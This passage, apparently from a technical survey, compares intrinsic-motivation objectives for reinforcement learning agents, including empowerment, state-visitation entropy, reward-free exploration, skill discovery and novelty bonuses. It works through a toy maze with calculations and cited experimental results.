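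The corridor in the example maze has no such slope. A short-sighted agent at the junction sees empowerment drop from 3.17 bits to zero, with no sign that it rises again later. Jung and colleagues note that it is an open question which systems have maxima that an agent can detect from far away. Even with a pendulum, the method succeeds because upright is both the most sensitive position and the usual goal. If the goal were to hold the pendulum at an angle, the agent would still move it to the top.

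### A taxi and its passenger

Jung and colleagues also calculated empowerment for a standard reinforcement learning problem that does have a defined endpoint. A taxi moves around a 5 by 5 grid, and each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. A passenger waits at one of four marked locations and wants to go to another. Counting the passenger's position and destination, there are 500 states.

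Three-step empowerment was generally high in central cells and low in corners. But it also rose within two steps of the passenger, because from there the taxi could change something other than its own position. Once the passenger was in the car, empowerment rose around the destination in the same way. A drop-off there had an especially large effect, since it ended the episode and returned the taxi to the centre of the grid. Empowerment therefore increased around the two places that matter for the task, without any reward for visiting them.

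This is some of the best evidence that empowerment can identify an endpoint, though Jung and colleagues did not run a taxi that acted on it. A taxi that greedily maximized empowerment might never complete the journey. When the taxi is beside a waiting passenger, its next three moves can leave the passenger either in the car or still waiting. Picking the passenger up removes the second possibility and adds no new ones until the destination is within three moves. The taxi can therefore keep more options open by staying near the passenger without picking them up. Even if it did pick the passenger up, empowerment would not direct it toward a destination more than three moves away.

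The drop-off scores highly only because the simulation then resets, which makes it more like the exit in variant B. If the simulation instead stopped for good when the passenger got out, the drop-off would lead to an absorbing state with no empowerment, like the exit in variant A.

### Costs, horizons and sums

A greedy agent that misses distant opportunities can look further ahead, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Four moves and a horizon of 12 give about 17 million sequences, and the work in each round of Blahut–Arimoto grows with the square of that number. The problem is most serious when actions have uncertain results, because in a deterministic maze a program can count the reachable cells instead.

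Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation that empowerment requires. Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the action sequences contributing most to empowerment, then extends each from where it ends. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) instead try a random sample of sequences. They used this method to control agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks, where those with different bodies reshaped their surroundings in different ways.

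A horizon can also be too long. In the maze of 10 by 10 cells, an agent that looks 100 moves ahead can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100$ everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. In the example room, empowerment also becomes the same everywhere at a horizon of four. The designer has to choose a horizon long enough for the exit to affect empowerment but short enough that empowerment still differs between places, which is difficult without knowing the size of the maze.

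Unlike path entropy, empowerment also does not add up over time. At the centre of the example room, the agent has 2 bits of one-step empowerment, and it still has 2 bits after any first move. But its two-step empowerment is 3.17 bits, not 4, because its 16 pairs of moves end in only nine cells. MOP's value can satisfy a Bellman equation because entropy along a path is a sum. Empowerment is defined for a single state, so a designer must add a rule for weighing present against future empowerment.

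One such rule treats the empowerment of each visited state as a reward and maximises the discounted total. At $\gamma=0.9$ with one-step empowerment, an agent following this rule gets $2/0.1=20$ from staying in the room and $0.9^3\times 31.7=23.1$ from taking a three-move corridor to the field. So it takes the exit door in variant B, where a greedy agent with the same one-step measure would stay inside. It would prefer the room if the corridor were longer than 4.4 moves. The threshold is the same for MOP because the ratio of the room's value to the field's is the same. But this agent always takes the better door, whereas the MOP agent takes it 87 per cent of the time when the corridor is three moves long.

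The researchers behind MOP object mainly to that lack of variety. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an early version of the paper by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, describes an empowerment agent that visited only a restricted part of a grid and kept a pole close to upright. In the later grid with two uncertain food sources, the empowerment agent followed an almost deterministic policy. The workshop paper *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023) likewise reports that empowerment agents settle into a small set of states and actions. This helps with keeping a pole upright, but it is a problem in a maze because of where the agent settles.

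Empowerment is also not a method of exploration. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to investigate the rest of its world, even if it knows little about that world. Jung and colleagues addressed this by adding a separate incentive that gives uncertain actions a higher score.

### Preparing for an unknown goal

For years, the claim that empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks rested mostly on examples, but *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, October 2026) proved a version of it. The paper first distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum control available from a state (as defined above), from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of behaviours actually exerts. Researchers often confuse the two. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to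 the top, where many routes are open. One that maximises effective empowerment goes down, by a different route for each behaviour.

Their proof uses the set of all distributions over future states that an agent could produce from a given starting state. The size of this set, measured by KL divergence, equals the agent's potential empowerment. If there are finitely many states and the unknown reward is equally likely to point in any direction, the starting state's empowerment sets a minimum on how much the agent can gain by adapting to the reward.

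The guarantee fails if some kinds of reward are more likely than others, and Ji and colleagues show that a highly empowered state may then offer no benefit. The theorem supports waiting at the centre when the exit could be anywhere, but not when exits follow a pattern, such as always being on the outer wall. The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds, where an agent can have unlimited empowerment over details that barely affect the reward.

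*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment in total bits over a period to compare it with $\log_2 N$, the number of bits needed to specify one of $N$ equally likely goals. Its definition also lets each action depend on what has happened so far, whereas the original definition fixes the whole action sequence in advance.

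### Larger worlds

Empowerment cannot be calculated exactly in a complex video game, so *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to estimate it. One policy practises a set of behaviours, called skills. A classifier then predicts which skill the agent used from its starting state and a later state. Good predictions mean that the skills have clearly different results, and the quality of the predictions gives a lower bound on the agent's empowerment at the starting state. A second policy learns to go to states where this estimate is high.

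The researchers tested the method in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Early in training, agents learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The theory had long predicted these behaviours, and the agents received no reward for any of them.

However, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. Otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment from precise control over its health or hunger, including skills that made its health worse. This was sensible, but it meant that the researchers, not the agent, chose which part of the world was worth controlling. Materials and tools also track progress fairly directly in such a game. In a maze, an agent whose empowerment was measured only over its inventory would collect keys but might never leave the maze.

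### Language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use empowerment to evaluate agents instead of motivating them. The agents are language models that play games or use websites by reading text descriptions and writing commands. Most tests of such agents require people to write tasks and define success. Song and colleagues wanted a measure of general ability that they could calculate from a record of what an agent did.

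They measure effective empowerment, the average information that an agent's present action gives about a state at a random later time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\,s_*\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $s_*$ is the later state, and the agent follows its own policy $\pi$. The formula doesn't take a maximum, so an agent that could do many things but always does the same one scores zero. To handle text, the EELMA algorithm converts each description into a list of numbers, so that different wordings of the same position get similar numbers. It then learns to predict later observations with and without the action as input, and takes the difference.

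In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could also calculate true empowerment, their estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent enclosed by immovable boxes had very low empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and more still when it could push the boxes. As the researchers added boxes or discs, both the agents' success and their empowerment relative to its theoretical maximum fell. Empowerment also correlated strongly with average performance on websites and in tasks that required software tools.

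These agents were pursuing goals given in their prompts, not empowerment. In the grid world, the goal was a randomly chosen square, so a capable agent took different actions from the same position in different runs. Those actions led to different places, which raises the empowerment score. EELMA never receives the goal, but the behaviour it measures depends on that goal. If every run had the same maze exit as its goal, an agent that always took one fixed shortest route would score zero, while a less reliable agent that sometimes strayed from the route could score higher.

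## Visiting all states equally

State-visitation entropy measures where a policy takes the agent, whereas empowerment measures what the agent could do from a state, whether or not it ever does it. This entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. An exit is one of those states, so an agent that maximises the entropy has to visit it, but has no reason to spend more time there than anywhere else.

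Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, start from the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state, and maximise the entropy of these shares:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad H(d_\pi)=-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\ln d_\pi(s).$$

The shares are averages over many runs as well as over time, so an agent that stays in one cell for a whole run can still score highly if it picks different cells on other runs.

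Path entropy measures how many ways the agent's future can unfold, and it can differ widely from state-visitation entropy. An agent that endlessly circles the eight outer cells of the example room has zero path entropy, because its next step is always certain. Its state-visitation entropy is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, nearly as high as the random walker's $\ln 9$, or 2.20. An agent stuck in a cell where all nine moves leave it in place has zero state-visitation entropy, but the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) still gives it $\ln 9$ for its choice at every step.

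### Rewarding rarely visited states

A designer cannot turn state-visitation entropy into a fixed reward for each state. The natural candidate, $-\ln d_\pi(s)$, is large for rarely visited states, but it changes with the policy. If its values were held fixed, an agent maximising it would go to the rarest state and stay there, making that state the most common one.

Hazan and colleagues therefore build up a collection of policies. Their algorithm starts with any policy and estimates how often it visits each state. It then defines a reward that is highest for the least-visited states and computes a policy that does well on that reward. It adds this policy to the collection with a small weight $\eta$ and scales down the older weights so that the total stays at one. The process then repeats, using the visits of the whole collection. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy at random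 according to the weights and follows it throughout.

Drawing one policy per run averages the policies' state distributions exactly. Entropy is a concave function of that distribution, so the algorithm can approach the maximum in small steps without getting stuck at a local maximum. Averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step doesn't provide this guarantee. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which the averaged policy has lower entropy than the two original policies have on average.

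In variant A of the example maze, suppose the first policy wanders evenly around the room. The exit is then the rarest state, so the next policy goes there. With $\eta=0.02$, the exit's share of the agent's time passes one tenth after six new policies. Each room cell is then rarer than the exit, so the next policy goes back to the room.

This assumes the agent has a map of the environment. Without one, the planning step assigns unfamiliar states the highest possible reward, and the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often in those states.

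### The exit gets one cell's share

The point where the algorithm settles is easy to calculate. Let $\gamma$ be so close to 1 that the few steps at the junction and in the corridor hardly count. If the agent takes variant A's exit door with probability $p$ and otherwise spreads its time evenly over the room, its entropy is that of the choice of door plus $(1-p)\ln 9$:

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln 9.$$

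The derivative is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}-\ln 9$, which is zero at $p=1/10$. The long-run distribution then covers ten states, nine in the room and one at the exit, and the agent spends a tenth of its time in each.

| Probability of the exit door | State-visitation entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0 |

An agent that always leaves gets the lowest possible score, and one that leaves half the time does worse than one that never leaves. The best policy beats never leaving by only 0.105 nats, so an algorithm that stops within 0.11 nats of the maximum might return a policy that never leaves.

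At the optimum, the agent reaches the exit on only one run in ten, so it does not meet the standard of reliably going to the exit and stopping. It stays at the exit only because it cannot leave. Its chance of reaching the exit at least once in ten runs is 65 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the random walker and about 4 in 100,000 for MOP at $\gamma=0.9$. If the room had 99 cells instead of nine, the agent would take the exit door on only one run in a hundred.

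The result changes with a shorter horizon, because the corridor's own cells then take up a noticeable share of the agent's time. If the states behind the exit door have entropy $H_1$ and those behind the room door have $H_2$, the best probability for the exit door is

$$p=\frac{e^{H_1}}{e^{H_1}+e^{H_2}}.$$

The quantity $e^{H}$ acts as an effective number of places. At $\gamma=0.9$ the room still counts as nine.

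| Corridor length $d$ | Effective places behind the exit door | Probability of the exit door |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 0.66 |

A longer corridor makes this agent more likely to leave, because every corridor cell is another state to visit. Under MOP and empowerment, a corridor counts against leaving because it offers no choices.

If the exit and its field in variant B together have 900 cells, an agent with a very long horizon takes the exit door on 900 runs out of 909, or 99 per cent. Once out, it spends about 0.1 per cent of its time on the exit cell.

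In both variants, the agent does best at reaching the exit on request. Its runs cover every cell, so if it records them, it can find its way to any cell a designer names.

### When someone names the exit later

The reward-free exploration framework of Jin and colleagues turns this kind of success into a guarantee. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, their algorithm needs on the order of

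$$\frac{H^5\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. With high probability, its policy for any later reward is then within $\epsilon$ of the best. The same records serve for any number of rewards, even if someone chooses each one after seeing how the agent handled the last. For a reward of 1 on entering a maze exit, $\epsilon=0.05$ means that the agent's chance of getting there within $H$ steps is at most five percentage points below the best achievable.

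The guarantee depends on how well the exploration data cover the states. For every state that some policy can reach at a given step with probability at least $\delta$, the data come from a distribution that visits the state at that step and takes each action there with at least $1/(2|S||A|H)$ times the highest probability any policy can achieve. Jin and colleagues set $\delta=\epsilon/(2|S|H^2)$. There are $|S|H$ combinations of state and step, and each can affect at most $H$ units of later reward, so ignoring all the states below this threshold lowers expected total reward by at most $\epsilon/2$.

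Once someone specifies a reward, the agent estimates the rules of the environment by counting what followed each action in its records. It then plans as if those estimates were correct. The plan works because the estimates accurately predict the total reward of every policy.

The factor $|S|^2$ arises because the agent does not know which outcomes will matter. If the reward is known, the agent only needs to estimate the average value of each action's result, which is a single number. To prepare for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of every possible next state. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound using an environment in which actions lead to many final states with nearly equal probabilities. A reward chosen afterwards can make any of the small differences between these probabilities important. In the example maze, every move has one certain result, so the agent can learn that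 result from a single try and has no probabilities to estimate.

According to Jin and colleagues, an exact maximiser of state-visitation entropy would provide similar coverage, but an approximate one must come within about $1/|S|$ of the maximum. This accuracy is needed because ignoring a state can lower the entropy only slightly, by about a tenth of a nat in the example maze with its ten long-run states. At an accuracy of $1/|S|$, the complexity of Hazan and colleagues' algorithm grows as $|S|^5$.

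Later work reduced the amount of data needed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes algorithms whose data requirements grow more slowly with the horizon. For large environments, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound that depends on the number of features describing a state rather than the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concludes that preparing for any reward requires no extra data in linear Markov decision processes, where the rules of the environment are linear in known features.

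All of these guarantees assume that someone can eventually specify the reward. But an agent often discovers a reward only by receiving it, as Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. If nobody can say which cell is the exit, the agent cannot look it up in its records. It has to search the maze again, and a policy that covers the maze quickly helps it do that.

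Visiting all states equally also differs from learning as much as possible. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes small environments where maximising state-visitation entropy misses information that another policy would gather.

### Learning a set of skills

Another way to prepare is to learn a set of skills, like those that Ji and colleagues used to estimate empowerment in Crafter, in the hope that one of them already leads to the exit. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method, DIAYN. Before each run, the agent draws a skill $z$ at random and follows the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$. A classifier $q(z\mid s)$ tries to guess the skill from the agent's current state, and the agent's reward is

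$$r_z(s)=\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, a state that reveals the skill for certain gives a reward of 2.30. A state that gives no clue gives zero.

Together with a small bonus for random actions, this approximately maximises the mutual information between skills and states plus the entropy of each skill's actions. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the mutual information term as empowerment for an agent whose actions are whole skills. They prove that, on a grid, the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in each of its states.

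In one test of DIAYN, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills followed overlapping paths through the hallway and separated in the room. DIAYN also learned several ways to complete mountain car, a goal-reaching task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to escape a valley. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

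DIAYN still needs information about a task before it can complete that task on purpose. Unlike agents trained to reach named goals, it receives only a skill number, and no one knows what the skill does until they try it. Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill with the highest task reward and then trained it further with that reward. In three locomotion tasks, the agent learned faster than one starting from scratch, although the comparison did not count pretraining steps.

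The number of skills can determine whether any of them reaches the exit. In variant A, the agent can stay in any of the eight outer cells of the room by pushing against a wall, but it cannot stay at the centre. If only long-run mutual information matters, the agent can therefore make up to eight skills perfectly distinguishable without leaving the room, but a ninth has to go to the exit.

### Which behaviours the skills can reach

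Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove results about maximising mutual information with no limit on the number of skills. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends in each state. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Any reward that depends only on the state is highest at some corner, and every corner is the best point for some such reward.

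The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners of the polytope, so each is optimal for some reward. The polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, but there are at most $|S|$ distinct skills, except in special cases where too many corners are equally far from the average. The skills therefore miss most of the behaviours that are optimal for some reward, and giving the agent more skill numbers only produces duplicates.

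This limit is less serious for mazes, because a maze with $|S|$ cells has only $|S|$ possible exits, so in principle there could be one skill for each. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but it implies that an absorbing exit will have its own skill if the agent can reliably reach it. Mutual information measures distance by KL divergence, and a policy that spends all its time at the exit is infinitely far from any average that excludes the exit.

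Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average state distribution of the skills is the best starting point for an unknown, worst-case reward. Maximising mutual information is equivalent to finding the distribution $\rho$ whose distance from the farthest achievable policy is smallest:

$$\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)=\min_{\rho}\max_{z} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big).$$

An agent that starts from this central point is never too far from the state distribution it has to adapt to. The proof measures the difficulty of adapting as a distance between state distributions, as if the agent could directly choose how much time to spend in each state. A real agent has to change its actions and find out where they lead, so Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model of adaptation as idealised.

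### Skills that travel far

Mutual information stops increasing once an observer can tell the skills apart. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that tiny differences are enough if the classifier can detect them. Two skills that take the agent to neighbouring corners of a room can therefore score as high as two that take it to opposite ends of a building.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, reward distance instead. They measure it by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which works even when the agent sees only camera images. METRA learns a map $\phi$ that gives each state a position in a small space, with states one step apart placed at most one unit apart. A skill $z$ is a direction in that space, and each step gives the reward

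$$r(s,z,s')=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z.$$

Over a run, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total is the distance the agent has moved in direction $z$.

If two skills with opposite directions both stay in the room in variant A, they do best in opposite corners, four steps apart. If one goes to the exit and the other to a corner, they end up $d+4$ steps apart along the path through the junction. METRA therefore sends one skill to the exit however long the corridor is, provided the runs are long enough. By contrast, mutual information would be just as high with both skills in the room. In variant B, the skill that goes to the exit would pass through it and keep going towards the far side of the field.

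METRA finds the exit because the exit is far from the start, and a nearby exit would not have this advantage. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* also points out that the reward is zero for repetitive movements, because the agent ends where it began. This hinders learning to dance but not getting out of a maze.

The contrast with mutual information may be less sharp than it looks. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), Zheng and colleagues analysed METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning and developed a related method, Contrastive Successor Features. In their experiments, both methods first learned skills and then trained a controller to choose among them for a task. The Atari paper's system, Wayfarer, learns skills while pursuing the task, so the task influences which skills it discovers.

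### Tests of pretraining without reward

Pratticò and colleagues' 2026 experiments provide the most direct recent evidence about mazes. Their method, ROVER, minimises $\sum_s d_\pi(s)^2$, the chance that two independent samples of the agent's position fall in the same state. In variant A, this also makes the agent spend exactly one tenth of its time at the exit. Where the agent has no data, ROVER's model predicts a move into an artificial sink state. Without the sink, the model's predictions can make places without data appear ideal to visit, and the agent alternates between expanding into new rooms and forgetting old ones.

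They trained agents for 250,000 steps in a continuous U-shaped maze, then measured how many of its cells 50 runs of the final policy visited:

| Method | Coverage from camera images | Coverage from position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 76% | 76% |
| ROVER | 81% | 83% |
| CIC (skill discovery) | 20% | 82% |
| APT (state entropy) | 65% | 65% |
| RND (novelty) | 24% | 48% |
| MAXENT (Hazan and colleagues) | 17% | 20% |

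Most of the methods covered less of the maze than random movement did. Pratticò and colleagues explain that several visit many places during training but optimise a reward that keeps changing. The policy concentrates on one region at a time, so the training data can be diverse while the final policy's behaviour is not. This comparison may be unfair to MAXENT, since Hazan and colleagues' guarantee applies to a collection of policies, not to the last one alone. ROVER's advantage over random movement is modest in this small maze, and ROVER optimised the coverage of positions, which the test also measured.

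In grid worlds made of several rooms or a maze, ROVER reached full coverage with far fewer samples than the other methods. Its final policy could cover the same environment again with about a tenth of the samples the initial exploration needed. Such fast coverage is useful when the agent must search for an exit it can recognise only on arrival.

Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) argue in *SEMDICE* that older methods struggle partly because many of them estimate the entropy of all their stored experience, including that of earlier policies, instead of the entropy of the current policy. SEMDICE corrects for this by reweighting the stored experience. In random environments with 20 states, it was the only method in the main comparison to reach the best possible policy. A version that used only fresh experience could also get there, but needed about 100 times as many samples.

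Lee and colleagues then tested agents on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which has twelve tasks with simulated walkers, four-legged robots and a robot arm. Each agent had 2 million steps without a reward, followed by 100,000 with one. SEMDICE adapted better than the earlier methods based on entropy or novelty, but worse than CIC, the skill-discovery method that did badly from images in the U-shaped maze. Four of the tasks require the arm to reach a target position, which is somewhat like finding an exit, but none involves a maze.

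*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark and tested eight methods, none of which solved it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance with a method that learns a model of the environment. According to that paper, however, the environment hardly changes between the two phases, which makes a learned model especially useful. An agent that must later find an exit has the same advantage only if it stays in the same maze.

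### What counts as a new state

The states of a grid maze are easy to define, but a robot's state also includes its joint angles and speeds, and an agent can keep finding new combinations of these without going anywhere. Park and colleagues report that methods that try to cover every state fail even for a simulated ant with 29 numbers in its state. They suggest that such an agent may spend its time on unfamiliar leg positions. METRA has less of this problem because it represents states in a small space, which has room only for the differences that take the most steps to cross. For an ant, these are mostly differences in location. Park and colleagues describe METRA as the first method to learn varied locomotion from images alone, without rewards, for a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

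For the same ant, Hazan and colleagues reduced the state by hand, keeping the two position coordinates and compressing the other 27 numbers into five random combinations. They divided each position coordinate into 16 intervals and each combination into 15, which makes about 194 million bins. The 100,000 steps they used to estimate each mixture's visits could reach at most 0.05 per cent of these bins. The ant visited more locations as the collection of policies grew, but the researchers had chosen to give position a privileged place in the count.

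The same choice can change the result in the example maze. Suppose the room contains a lamp that switches at random among ten colours, and the agent sees it only from inside the room. If the state includes the colour, the room has 90 states, and the exit's share in variant A falls from 1/10 to 1/91, making the agent about a ninth as likely to leave.

Some designers now deliberately choose which differences matter. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses models trained on images and text to score states, then adjusts the skill-discovery reward so that the agent favours behaviour people want. *COLLIE* (2026) describes a wider group of methods that use prior knowledge to avoid unnecessary exploration. If that knowledge includes what an exit looks like, the agent no longer treats the exit like any other state.

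## Seeking novelty and prediction error in mazes and video games

A designer can also reward an agent for encountering what it has rarely encountered before. Under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) or empowerment, a place keeps its value however often the agent visits it, whereas a novelty reward fades as the agent gains experience. A new exit can therefore attract a novelty-seeking agent temporarily, even if nothing lies beyond it.

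### Three measures of novelty

The simplest measure is a count bonus. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, over all its runs so far, a visit earns

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Earlier researchers used both this formula and $1/n(s)$, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. (This is Yuri Burda of OpenAI, not the Burda who studied the maximal entropy random walk.)

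Counting works in a maze made of cells, but an agent with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) with a "pseudo-count". The agent trains a model that assigns each image a probability $\psi$, then works out the probability $\psi'$ that the model would assign after seeing the image once more. If the agent had seen the image $N$ times out of $n$, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives the formula in the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022):

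$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\psi(s)\,\big(1-\psi'(s)\big)}{\psi'(s)-\psi(s)}.$$

If seeing an image once more would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.143, the agent treats the image as one it has seen twice. An image the agent has never seen can still have a positive count if it resembles familiar ones.

A second approach rewards the agent for being wrong. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues train a forward model $f$ that predicts what each action will lead to, and use the size of its error as the reward:

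$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|f(\phi(s_t),a_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the scale and $\phi$ turns an image into a short list of features. A second model learns these features by predicting which action took the agent from one state to the next. The features therefore tend to capture what the agent's actions affect and leave out things such as passing clouds.

Random network distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, doesn't predict the future at all. A neural network $g$ with fixed random weights turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected, and its error is the reward:

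$$r(x)=\big\|\hat g(x)-g(x)\big\|^2.$$

The numbers are arbitrary and are useful only because $\hat g$ reproduces them well for the kinds of observation it has been trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training $\hat g$ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as they put more of that digit into the mixture.

### The example maze over repeated runs

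Suppose an agent with a count bonus has a map of variant A and starts every run at the junction. It takes whichever door leads to the larger total bonus for that run. If we ignore the corridor for simplicity and allow 36 steps per run in the room or at the exit, the agent can visit each of the room's nine cells four times or the single exit cell 36 times.

| Run | Bonus in the room | Bonus at the exit | Door taken |
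|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.06 | 10.62 | Room |
| 2 | 14.28 | 10.62 | Room |
| 3 | 11.16 | 10.62 | Room |
| 4 | 9.48 | 10.62 | Exit |
| 5 | 9.48 | 4.95 | Room |
| 15 | 4.88 | 4.95 | Exit |
| 25 | 3.78 | 3.80 | Exit |

The agent chooses the exit on the fourth run because it has never been there, while it has visited every cell of the room 12 times. A single stay then cuts the exit's value by more than half, and the agent spends the next ten runs in the room. It returns to the exit on runs 15 and 25, and after that on about one run in ten. An agent that maximises state-visitation entropy ends up choosing the exit equally often, because both agents even out their visits.

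A random walker would take the exit door on about 12 of the first 25 runs, compared with three for this agent. The walker would also find the exit sooner, after two runs on average. The count bonus delays discovery because the room contains nine new cells and the exit is only one.

In variant B, the field is large enough for the agent to enter a new cell at every step of the first run, which is worth 36. The agent therefore leaves by the exit door immediately on every run until much of the field is familiar. Each time, it walks through the exit cell without stopping.

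Prediction error fades even faster in this maze. Each move always has the same result, so a model that remembers what it has seen learns that result in one try. Once the agent has learned every move, all the rewards are zero and it has no preference between the doors.

### Playing games without a score

Fading rewards did surprisingly well in video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, using prediction error as the only reward. The agents saw the screen, but the researchers used the game score only afterwards, to measure how well the agents had played.

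The agents outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used features learned as in Pathak and colleagues' method, and in 70 per cent when they used features from a fixed random network. Beating a random player is a low standard, but in some games the agents did about as well as agents trained on the score itself.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant learned something like walking. Another agent learned to intercept and hit two balls with a single paddle.

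The researchers also removed a hidden source of information about the goal. Most training programs tell the agent when a game ends and stop adding up its reward at that point. An agent that collects a positive reward at every step then has a reason to stay alive, whatever the reward is for. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues therefore included rewards after death in the agent's expected reward, so that dying was like any other transition in the game.

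### Does game design explain the success?

The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that death returns the player to the beginning of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Progress usually makes the game harder to predict. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the player knocks bricks out, and the wall returns to its original, familiar state when the player runs out of lives. Game designers reward good play with new scenes, so an agent that looks for new scenes tends to play well.

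Montezuma's Revenge is a good test of RND because its rewards are so far apart that ordinary agents often find none. Agents trained only on the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one run found 21. They also scored points, because opening some of the doors to new rooms requires keys, and picking up a key earns points.

The agents explored more when their expected reward continued past the end of a game. This supports the explanation, since it suggests that having to start again from familiar rooms is enough to deter an agent from dying. Losing a life sometimes brought a high bonus itself, though. During one agent's run, many peaks in the bonus occurred when it lost a life or barely escaped an enemy.

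In the same experiments, the bonus wore off. In four of five runs with the longest horizon, the agent's best score was 6,700 points, but it did not keep scoring that high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to repeat its interactions with objects once they became familiar. Similarly, the agent in the example maze reaches the exit and then mostly stays away.

The explanation also predicts failures in games where finding new scenes has little to do with scoring points, and some occurred. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random players, although poor exploration may have contributed. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, a player has to end the rally to score, but when curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer until they ran into a limit of the emulator and the screen began to change colour at random.

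This evidence mostly comes from comparing different games. A more direct test would change what happens after a death in a single game, for example by sending the player to new scenery each time. If the explanation is right, a curious agent should then start dying on purpose.

In a maze program, success can return the agent to familiar ground, as death does in Breakout. If the program sends the agent back to the junction as soon as it reaches the exit, a curious agent would learn to avoid the exit. If each exit opened onto a new maze, the same agent would go through one exit after another.

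### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error has the well-known weakness that it can distract an agent from its goal. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov et al., 2018) describes an agent that is searching a maze for a valuable goal and also has a TV remote. Each press of the button brings up an unpredictable channel, so an agent that seeks surprise keeps changing channels instead of searching the maze.

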